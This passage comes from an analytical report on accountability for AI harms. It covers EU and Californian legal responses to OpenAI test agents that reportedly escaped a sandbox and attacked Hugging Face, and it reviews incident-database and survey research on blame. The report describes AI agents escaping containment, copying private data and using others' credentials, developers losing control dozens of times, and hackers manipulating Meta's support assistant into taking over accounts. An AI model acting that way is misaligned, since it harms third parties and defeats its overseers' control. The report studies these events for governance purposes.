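A better argument for applying the Act is that its duties on systemic risk, which cover loss of control, begin before a model is released. The European Commission told Soares that they apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. On this view, the duties have to start that early because some dangers, such as a model escaping a sandbox, can arise before release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release to the public.

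The Commission seems to be acting on this view. Soares reports that it acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, in which models under test escaped and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The Act could require that report only if it covers at least some testing. But this is a regulator's reading of its own powers, and a court could disagree.

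The argument is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when OpenAI disclosed the incident. Its agents had copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The argument is weakest for the internal model, which had no planned release date to count back from. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. If that were literally true, much of the doubt about the AI Act would disappear, but OpenAI describes the main model as internal-only.

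Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers of the Commission's AI Office apply to models still in testing. He calls the Act "product legislation", built on concepts such as placing on the market and putting into service. The Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these powers have little effect on a model that was never placed on the market.

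Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin sees a practical weakness in the powers even where they apply, because a provider can say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. He is more interested in which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggests checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Regulators might also require a developer to restrict its models' internet access until it has solved a safety problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers already exist but the AI Office lacks the staff, expertise and political support to use them.

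EU liability law would not fill the gap. Gori notes that under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether it should be enough for a company to say "I didn't want this to happen", or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it. In any case, the Directive compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face could not claim under it.

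### People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation oversees. The complaint rejects the idea of a "rogue" AI and refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", which presents the company as the attacker. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

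The first of the suit's two legal bases is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. The label for the model's behaviour matters less to this kind of claim, as in the other states' suits over ChatGPT.

The second basis is *public nuisance*, an interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta must connect a break-in at one company to a danger to everyone, so he cites repeated incidents. The complaint alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information, and states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint also says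 that people who rely on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments.

Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, the return of improperly obtained money, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements to consumers, but orders that slowed OpenAI's research could still cost it more than the fines.

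OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. His first point could hurt the company, because it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when every lab knew about it. That point helps the company only if the labs learned of the problem mainly from the July attack.

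The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In August, OpenAI said that its own security alert on 19 July led it to the agents and that it then notified Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring therefore either detected the agents late, if its August account is right, or left a victim to detect the attack, if the complaint is right.

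No court has ruled on any of this. A week after the filing, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported only that Bonta had described the suit in his newsletter, where he accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety". By contrast, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

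### Tracing an agent to its operator

A victim can complain or sue only if it knows whose agent caused the harm. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own models until 20 July. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it told the affected organisations only on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing, so they depended on Anthropic to come forward. Google's incidents took place in May and became public in September.

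Some researchers in AI governance propose giving every agent an identifier that links it to the company or person running it. A website could then record which agents had visited and report a harmful one to its operator. This should work well for shopping or booking agents whose operators have no reason to hide.

An identifier would have helped much less at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents worked partly from another firm's cloud service and used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's own users, so the trail would have led first to people who had done nothing wrong. An identifier also has to keep working when an agent tries to get around controls. A sandbox could attach one to outgoing traffic, but only if the traffic leaves by the expected route.

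The developer's own logs are better evidence. Anthropic started its search on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the delay since April happened because it had not searched earlier. A legal duty to keep such logs, search them when a victim reports an attack, and tell the victim what they contain would close much of the gap in evidence for large developers. It would do little about models that anyone can download and run privately, because the developer has no logs to search. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable hacking ability soon.

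## What incident databases show about categories and accountability

Incident databases cover thousands of AI harms, whereas lawsuits cover only a few prominent ones, so researchers can use the databases to check whether the category of a harm is associated with who is held responsible for it. They often use the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's incident monitor. Sean McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish their findings. AI incidents are rarely investigated this way, so the databases consist mostly of press reports that editors or software have grouped by incident.

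Nearly all the recorded harm happened after release. Using the MIT repository's timing code, the AI Incident Database lists 958 incidents as post-deployment, 22 as pre-deployment and eight as "other". This is as expected, since harm usually requires someone to be using the product, but the post-deployment label hides developers' earlier decisions, such as the choice of training data.

### Which harms companies tell investors about

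Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues used these filings to see which AI harms companies treat as their own problem. They merged the three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and kept the 1,901 in which a registered company had provided or deployed the system and had filed reports both before and after the incident.

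Two versions of Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did most of the coding. The main one assigned each incident one of the MIT repository's 24 risk types and looked for the same types in the filings. The other recoded samples as a check. On 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An incident counted as disclosed if the company had named that type of risk in its filings by the first regular filing after the incident.

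By that measure, companies disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of "system failures", a group that covers unreliable systems, false information and attacks on AI systems. They did so for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the information environment and concentration of power. Two incidents from November 2024 at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet had already listed "harmful content" as a risk of AI in its filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet did not list this type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

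The size of the gap depends on how finely the coders divide harms. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with broader categories.

| A filing counts if it names | System failures disclosed | Social system harms disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 67% | 2% |
| Any risk in the same one of seven domains | 67% | 42% |
| Any AI harm at all | 80% | 67% |

Matching by the seven domains is looser because the MIT repository puts false information and damage to the information environment in the same domain. A company that had warned investors about chatbot errors would then count as having warned them about the decline of public debate. The narrow match is the better test for that reason, but the 2% figure still depends partly on how the categories are drawn, as well as on what the companies disclosed.

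Disclosure also varied with the company's role. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Tesla probably raises the first figure, because it had warned investors about driver-assistance crashes before most of its incidents.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm once somebody can make them pay for it. The victim of a privacy breach can complain or sue, whereas damage to public debate affects everyone and rarely gives anyone a claim. This is plausible, but they studied filings, not costs, so they cannot tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or the company kept quiet about it.

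Disclosure is also a weak form of accountability. In the domain that covers AI failures, 383 incidents counted as disclosed, and in the filings for 245 of them, companies named only themselves as the party harmed. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents.

### Who responds after an incident

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked at what happens after a harm becomes public. They sorted all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database at the time by whether the record identified a developer and a deployer. They then read the reports on 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one response.

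The tags were meant to mark official statements by developers or deployers, but only five of the 163 tagged reports were such statements. Others quoted a company's answer to a journalist or regulator, or recorded what victims, parents and lawmakers did.

One organisation was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents but in 29% of those with a tagged response. Tagged responses were therefore about four times as common when neither party was known (about 14 of 90 incidents) as when one organisation filled both roles (about 16 of 430).

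Richards and colleagues conclude that an identifiable responsible party does not bring more accountability. Their numbers support a narrower claim, because an unknown developer cannot issue a statement and the responses in the second group came from other people. In 2023, for example, fake nude images of girls circulated at a high school in New Jersey. Parents organised meetings, the principal promised to raise awareness, the police investigated, and members of Congress reintroduced a bill. The 21 tagged responses to that incident are evidence of public demand for accountability, which was perhaps so strong because the victims had so little legal recourse.

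About 80% of the incidents in which neither party was known involved deepfakes, and lawmakers focused on punishing the people who make them. Richards and colleagues point out that this debate paid little attention to social media companies, whose services let people share such images under false names.

Companies that did respond often shifted the blame to others in the value chain. A tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, which may have been a robustness failure. A spokesperson for the developer said that customers could tailor the tool to their own practice, which made the errors the deployer's problem. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented names, a possible governance failure by a deployer. It shifted the blame to a supplier, which it said had assured it that humans wrote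 the articles.

A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. After its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, Microsoft published a blog post. When Microsoft later harmed an organisation rather than individual users, it opened an official inquiry within a month. Two cases are weak evidence, and Richards and colleagues call the pattern tentative.

### What failed: the model, the user or the setting

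In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues examined 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. Two researchers coded the incidents by hand and settled disagreements through discussion. They gave each incident one primary failure, the one closest to the harm, and grouped the failures into four families. They stated who can act on each.

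| Family of failure | Incidents | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and contextual | 779 (59%) | No single party: it depends on the product, the institution using it and the rules around it |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 (22%) | Platforms, through their controls on users |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 (15%) | Developers |
| Privacy and data governance | 59 (4%) | Developers and deployers jointly |

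The last column assigns responsibility by definition, because Jiao and colleagues did not record who provided or deployed each system. It attributes the 196 technical failures to developers, whether or not anyone had found a developer at fault.

As in the MIT repository, a single code can assign responsibility to the wrong party. At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a robustness failure, which their rule assigns to the developer to fix. But they call the software's error ordinary and attribute its severity to a procedure that didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. They conclude that the deploying institution could have prevented the harm, but their totals don't include the missing check.

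Two other studies put much more weight on the model. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, reviewed more than 700 incidents and selected failures of text chatbots that could harm the organisation deploying them. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) coded 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database and allowed each to have several categories.

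| Study | Sample | What the coders recorded | Model at fault | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Incidents involving children | The failure closest to the harm | 15% | 22% |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Text chatbots | The cause, from the deployer's viewpoint | 76% | 15% |
| Gao and colleagues | All kinds of AI | Every category that applied | 50% unreliable, 32% harmful output | 28% malicious, 31% irresponsible |

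Part of the difference comes from the samples. A third of the incidents involving children concern sexualisation or sexual exploitation, often with image generators, which a collection of chatbot conversations leaves out. The coding rules also matter. Snap's chatbot My AI discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this as a product in the wrong setting, but someone who started from the chatbot's words could reasonably call it a defect in the model.

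When coders could choose several categories, they used about 1.5 per incident on average. Gao and colleagues could therefore classify a crash under both system unreliability and the driver's overreliance on the system, instead of having to choose one.

### What developers worry about

Gao and colleagues also asked developers which failures concerned them. They interviewed 16 people who build products on models that others have trained, then had 86 practitioners rate the importance of each concern from 1 to 5.

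| Concern | Average importance | Share of the 874 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to adapt the model | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Data used to train the original model | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Data storage and management | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable model | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
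| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The concerns that developers rated highest are among the rarest in the database. Gao and colleagues infer that developers pay too little attention to misuse. The ratings only weakly support this, since every concern scored above 4. The developers' products also differed from those in the database: safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, were involved in about 20% of the incidents but made up 9% of the projects that survey respondents described.

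Data problems are probably more common than the last column suggests because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the database records what users experience. If unrepresentative data led a hiring tool to reject women, a journalist would report the rejections, and the person coding the incident would probably file it under biased output. The developer who prepared the data might be the only person able to trace the rejections to it.

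Some interviewees described passing responsibility to others. One used disclaimers in the documentation to avoid responsibility for failures, which moves responsibility towards users. Another said that many developers choose Meta's models and "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side", which moves it towards the original developer.

### Who counts as the deployer, and what counts as misuse

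In April 2026 hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them take over the accounts. The AI Incident Database lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Its guide for editors defines deployers as those "responsible for the intelligent system when it is deployed in the real world", a definition that fits poorly with people who tricked the system. Allmendinger and colleagues apply the AI Act's definition and count only Meta, as both provider and deployer. Richards and colleagues used the database's entries but changed a deployer recorded as "unknown-hacker" to "unknown".

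Anyone who counted responsible parties straight from the database would therefore attribute part of this incident to the hackers, but Allmendinger and colleagues attribute all of it to Meta. They also code it as a security vulnerability, so it counts towards the 67% for system failures, although many people would call it misuse.

Allmendinger and colleagues have a separate code for misuse. Their coders noted the purpose the provider gave for the system, then judged whether the harm arose from that use or from misuse. If it was misuse, they recorded whether it was by the deployer, a user or a third party. Whether misuse was foreseeable matters under the AI Act, but they did not judge this because they considered it a legal question. The paper does not report how many incidents received each code.

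Under these instructions, the Instagram attack would probably count as both misuse by a third party and a system failure. The search that led to Angela Lipps's arrest would probably count as intended use, since the police used a face-search tool to search for a face, even though they then relied too heavily on the match.

The nearest published figures are for the MIT repository's misuse domain, which makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched to filings. Of the 3,828 misuse incidents, 1,706 have no organisation listed as the system's provider or deployer. The study of filings therefore provides little evidence about misuse, the category in which responsibility is often hardest to assign.

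Coders can also agree that an incident is misuse but assign it to different parties. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nude images of female classmates. Jiao and colleagues code this as malicious use, which their rule assigns to platforms because platforms can control what users do. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse would point to the students instead.

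Richards and colleagues list the same case among incidents with no known developer or deployer. Somebody evidently made and sold the app, so "unknown" here means only that the database did not record who. In discussing the case, Jiao and colleagues place the decisive control with the image generator, whose maker could have restricted what it produced, but the code they gave the case does not show this.

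### What the records leave out

Journalists tend to report harms that are sudden, shocking or already in court. A chatbot that slowly makes a teenager dependent on it may never produce an event with a date to record. The sources are also mostly in English. A few people, mainly editors, have each submitted hundreds of reports to the AI Incident Database, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this explains some of its focus on police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound. In the study of securities filings, five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The percentages in all these studies therefore describe what people reported and are a poor guide to how often each kind of harm occurs.

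Press reports also rarely explain why a system failed, which an investigator would need to know to tell a data problem from a robustness failure. The federal report on the Uber crash did explain why the system failed.

Coding the incidents also adds uncertainty. Jiao and colleagues' two human coders had an agreement score of only 0.67 on the type of failure, and researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions. The coders disagreed most about codes within the same family, such as improper and malicious use, so the totals for whole families may be more reliable than that score suggests.

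The two Claude models agreed more often, with a kappa of about 0.9 on risk types, though models from one company may share mistakes. They also had to support each label with a quotation from the record. This discourages invention, but it ties the label to the journalist's wording. If one article says a driver misused Autopilot and another says Autopilot failed, a coder can find a quotation for either label. Richards and colleagues note that journalists blamed the company when Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, so press coverage does not always make the driver a moral crumple zone.

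None of these studies tests whether a label changes who answers for a harm. The researchers assigned their category codes afterwards, so the codes could not have influenced what companies told investors or how the public reacted. Companies disclosed unreliable systems far more often than disinformation, but these harms also differ in their victims and in how likely they are to lead to a lawsuit. Incidents with dozens of press reports describing the same facts in different words come closest to a test, but the databases do not record whom the readers of each report held responsible.

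## Experiments and surveys on whom people hold responsible

Researchers can also ask people directly whom they hold responsible. They usually give one group a short invented story about an AI harm and another group a slightly different version, then ask both how responsible each party was. If the groups answer differently, the change in the story is the likely reason.

In a 2022 survey about surgical robots, blame moved from the surgeon to the manufacturer as the scenario changed. More recent experiments using stories about AI agents and chatbots give a better idea of which changes matter.

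### Who chose to hack the bank?

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story in which a widely used AI hacks hundreds of accounts at an invented bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. The user, Henry Brown, wants money for a political campaign. About 160 people in the UK and the US each read one of three versions:

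- Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into the bank's accounts.
- Brown asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides to hack the bank.
- Brown mentions that he hopes to fund a campaign, and the AI decides both to seek money and to hack the bank for it.

Participants then rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome. They rated each party separately, so the scores did not have to add up to 100.

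| Version | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| AI chose the method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The first version is a clear case of misuse, while the other two are closer to misalignment. When the AI chose the method, the user's causal rating was 31 points lower and the AI's was 18 points higher. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. Participants seem to have cared about who decided to commit the crime, but not about any further independence the AI had.

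Participants gave Brown a blame score of about 50 even when he had only made a vague request. That seems harsh, but the AI was the only other party in the story they could blame.

Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. A human who hacked the bank on an AI's orders scored 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a human's orders. When the hacker received only the vague request for money, the human scored 94 and the AI 74. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer than an AI to refuse an instruction or act on their own initiative.

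People judged Brown most harshly in the versions where he had real control, so these results don't clearly support Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine. Research on cars also shows no general rule that the human takes the blame. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both made a mistake, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more.

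### Adding a developer

The first stories left out the AI's developer. In a further study with 160 people, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to two of the versions. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where the AI chose the method, the developer had not tested the AI properly. Brown had also left it running while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise it.

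| Causal rating | User ordered it: no developer in story | User ordered it: developer in story | AI chose it: no developer in story | AI chose it: developer in story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 82 | 86 | 51 | 38 |
| AI | 62 | 54 | 80 | 73 |
| Developer | – | 78 | – | Similar to the AI |

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unaffected. The averages only partly support this. The user's causal rating fell by 13 points when the AI chose the method. When the user ordered the hacking, his ratings for causation and blame did not fall, and participants only thought him less able to foresee the outcome (71, down from 81). The AI's averages also fell by six to eight points.

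The 13-point fall came even though Brown looked worse in the new story, where he went shopping while the AI ran unsupervised. This suggests that people judge a user more leniently when they can also hold a company responsible. However, the two stories came from separate studies and differed in several details, so the developer's presence may not explain the whole fall.

The version in which Brown ordered the crime is the most relevant to companies that blame misuse. Participants blamed him more than the developer (88 against 78), but the difference between the causal ratings for the two was not statistically significant. They also rated the developer as better able than Brown to foresee the harm (81 against 71). A jury that agreed would probably doubt a company's claim that such misuse was unforeseeable. However, the story stated as fact that the developer knew of the danger and put speed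 first, which a real company would dispute in court.

Participants judged the developer about equally harshly whether it had ignored its test results or had failed to test properly. Under Critch and Russell's decision tree, the first could count as "willful indifference" and the second as a harm that was "worse than expected". This distinction seems to have mattered less to the public, though the user's behaviour also differed between the two stories.

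Participants also judged causation differently from lawyers, who often ask whether the harm would have happened without a party's act. When the scenario included a developer and Brown ordered the hacking, participants gave Brown the highest causal rating. Yet they thought the losses fairly likely even without him (59 out of 100) and much less likely without the AI (24).

Carro and Lagnado write that their findings run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when an AI had chosen a crime by itself. Their results are good evidence that the public will look for a responsible human, but they do not refute Matthias, because a survey of what people think cannot show whether it is just to hold anyone responsible.

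### Dividing the AI into parts

In another study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. This made little difference when Brown had ordered the crime. When the AI chose the method, Brown's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story treated the AI as a single system, and his blame rating was 28, compared with 50. The model's causal rating was 69 and the tool's was 78.

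Brown acted the same way, and the bank lost its money in much the same way. The story only gave more detail about what happened inside the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over more components and so left less for the user, even though the scores did not have to add up to a fixed total. This comparison, like the one for the developer, is between separate studies.

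A risk label can bring some parties to mind and leave out others. "Misuse" draws attention to a user, whereas a diagram of the whole value chain shows many firms and components. If people divide responsibility among the parties they are shown, they may blame a user more for the same act when it is labelled "misuse" than when they see the full diagram.

### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

If jurors think an AI was partly at fault, its share has to go to someone who can pay. Nguyen and colleagues studied where it goes by asking 199 people in the US to act as jurors. Each judged two of four stories about unintentional harm:

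- a fake kidnapping scam that relied on a cloned voice
- an AI weight-loss plan that a user passed on to a friend with kidney problems
- an unpublished manuscript that leaked after an editor put it into an AI system
- an AI system that deleted important business data.

Participants first learned simplified versions of three legal tests: whether a party had been careless, whether the harm would have happened without its actions, and whether it could have foreseen the harm. The experiment then had three phases.

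1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.
2. They learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into payments, and divided it once more while a calculator showed how much each party might owe.

The stories had no separate developer. Nguyen and colleagues expect that when the developer and the deployer are different companies, they will usually split the cost by contract or settlement. The experiment therefore shows how people shift fault among the company behind an AI, its user and the victim, but not how they would choose between a developer and a deployer.

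In the first phase, 36% of the participants who passed the attention checks (69 of 190) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The share of judgments that did so ranged from about 10% for the weight-loss plan to 40% for the leaked manuscript. Participants blamed the AI more often in the two stories where the deployer had also contributed to the harm.

Some participants treated the AI as independent of the company. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data and assigned the company no separate blame because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI a smaller share of the fault for leaking the manuscript because they thought the deployer was responsible for teaching it not to. People who saw the AI systems they used as more human-like were barely more likely to blame the AI in the stories.

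### Why the estimate runs from 27% to 73%

In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues looked for "blame leakage", in which some of the AI's fault goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Three participants, here called A, B and C, had divided the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way in the first phase but then made different choices.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
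| First phase, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second phase, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second phase, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second phase, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's 15% to the deployer. Juror B scaled up the other three parties' shares proportionally so that they totaled 100%. If the AI had *a* percent of the fault and another party had *s* percent, that party's new share is 100 × *s* / (100 − *a*). The deployer's new share is therefore 100 × 40 / 85, or about 47%. Juror C more than doubled the victim's share and gave the deployer less than before, even though the AI no longer had a share.

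The higher estimate assumes that the deployer should take on all of the AI's fault. By that standard, jurors B and C both shifted some of it to other parties, as did 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). The lower estimate treats scaling up the other shares as fair and counts only cases like juror C's, which make up 26 of 95 judgments (27%). It leaves out two participants who had given the AI all the fault and so had no other shares to scale.

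Which estimate is better depends on whether the AI is more like an employee or a bankrupt defendant. If it is like an employee, the deployer should answer for all of its fault, as employers generally do. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, US law more often divides its share proportionally among the other parties. Choosing between these comparisons is also a choice of label, and it changes how much blame seems to have gone to the wrong party.

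This can cost a victim money. If the leaked manuscript caused a loss of $100,000 and the law reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would receive $90,000 under juror A's division of fault and $75,000 under juror C's. In the 71 judgments behind the higher estimate, blame moved only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31 and to both in 17.

Even the lower estimate may be too high, because some people would give different percentages if they answered the same question twice. Nguyen and colleagues ignored very small changes, but they would still have counted larger random ones.

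### How closely jurors followed the facts

Nguyen and colleagues also asked participants yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. The answers predicted well which party received more of the fault. When a participant's answers counted more heavily against one of two parties that had unintentionally contributed to the harm, that party received at least as much fault in 84% of second-phase comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random.

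The answers were much less useful for predicting the size of each share. When a participant answered identically about two such parties, the parties' shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. People who agree on the facts may agree on who was more at fault but not on how much more. If a label has its own effect, it may be easier to find in the size of the shares than in their order.

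In the third phase, some jurors had learned of a liability threshold. Ten of their 258 judgments crossed it, as did three of 131 in a comparison group that had not learned of it.

A few changes looked suspicious because they were just large enough to alter the legal outcome. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, which made it liable for the whole award apart from the victim's own share. The participant justified this by assuming, without support from the story, that the deployer had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe. Another lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, which let the victim recover money, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Such cases were rare, but they show that people can change their account of the facts along with their verdict.

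### Which party experts want to act

These experiments asked members of the public to judge harms that had already happened. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists who should deal with AI risks before harm occurs. The survey used the 24 categories from the MIT repository, so it can show whether experts assign responsibility differently by category.

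The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's ratings and reasons. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per category ranged from 34 to 163.

For each risk, they rated seven types of party from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The parties were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, users, affected people, and "governance actors" such as governments, regulators and standards bodies.

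General-purpose developers had a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, and governance actors did for most. Deployers' ratings were often moderate to high. Users' ratings were moderate at most, and affected people usually scored 2 or 3, although experts considered these two groups the most vulnerable to AI risks.

The category of risk therefore made little difference to the position of general-purpose developers. It matters much more when people ask who causes a risk. Documents in the MIT repository mostly attribute cyberattacks to humans but robustness failures to AI. The experts agreed that general-purpose developers are highly responsible, particularly for malicious use and for the safety of AI systems. They could accept that a criminal causes a cyberattack and still want the developer to do the most to prevent it, as Google DeepMind's researchers do.

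One reason was that a developer's decisions affect every product built on its model. One expert compared this with social media, where individuals are responsible for the misinformation they share but platforms are "the best point of intervention". Saeri and colleagues add that deployers and users may act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms.

### Where the experts disagreed

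Individual comments suggest that the type of harm can still change a party's apparent responsibility.

One expert held deployers most responsible for privacy because they choose the suppliers, decide how long to keep data and deal directly with users. Another gave deployers the main responsibility for security, arguing that the weakness is in the whole AI system, not just the model.

One expert wanted to hold users more responsible for discrimination than the developers of general-purpose AI. The expert compared an AI model to a knife and argued that if manufacturers were more responsible than attackers for knife crime, they would eventually sell only blunt knives. Another expert wanted to hold infrastructure providers responsible for discrimination because they decide which bias-detection tools to offer customers and at what price.

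Another participant changed the deployer's rating to "primarily responsible" for pollution of the information ecosystem after others' comments made it clear that this harm appears at deployment. This participant assigned responsibility based on when in the life cycle the risk appears, and people can also do so based on a risk's label. These are individual opinions, however, and the group may not have shared them.

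The ratings are also hard to interpret because the survey's definition of responsibility combined a party's obligation to act, its ability to act and its contribution to the harm. A developer could receive a 5 mainly because it has the engineers to fix a problem or mainly because it caused the problem. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these factors. They also did not ask who deserves blame or should pay after a harm, so a low rating for users does not mean that a fraudster is only slightly to blame for fraud.

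People can divide responsibility differently when asked who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more.

The results may also not apply well to smaller harms. The same survey asked experts about catastrophes that could kill more than a million people, and it makes sense to hold developers and governments responsible for those. In a case like the wrongful arrest of Angela Lipps, the detective was better placed to prevent the harm. Some experts nominated themselves for the survey, 79% of those who gave their region came from Europe or North America, and only nine worked for leading AI companies.

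More evidence would not resolve all disputes about responsibility. Saeri and colleagues describe these disputes as largely normative, because they depend on how much weight one gives to the party closest to a harm compared with parties further removed from it.

MIT's *Who do experts think should bear responsibility for addressing AI risks?* presents the ratings as a grid with a row for each risk and a column for each type of party, so readers can look along a row to see whom experts hold responsible for that risk. A company that used the grid this way would be assigning responsibility directly from the category it gave the risk. Choosing the wrong row would rarely make general-purpose developers look unimportant, but it could change what a deployer thought it had to do.

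### The missing test of labels

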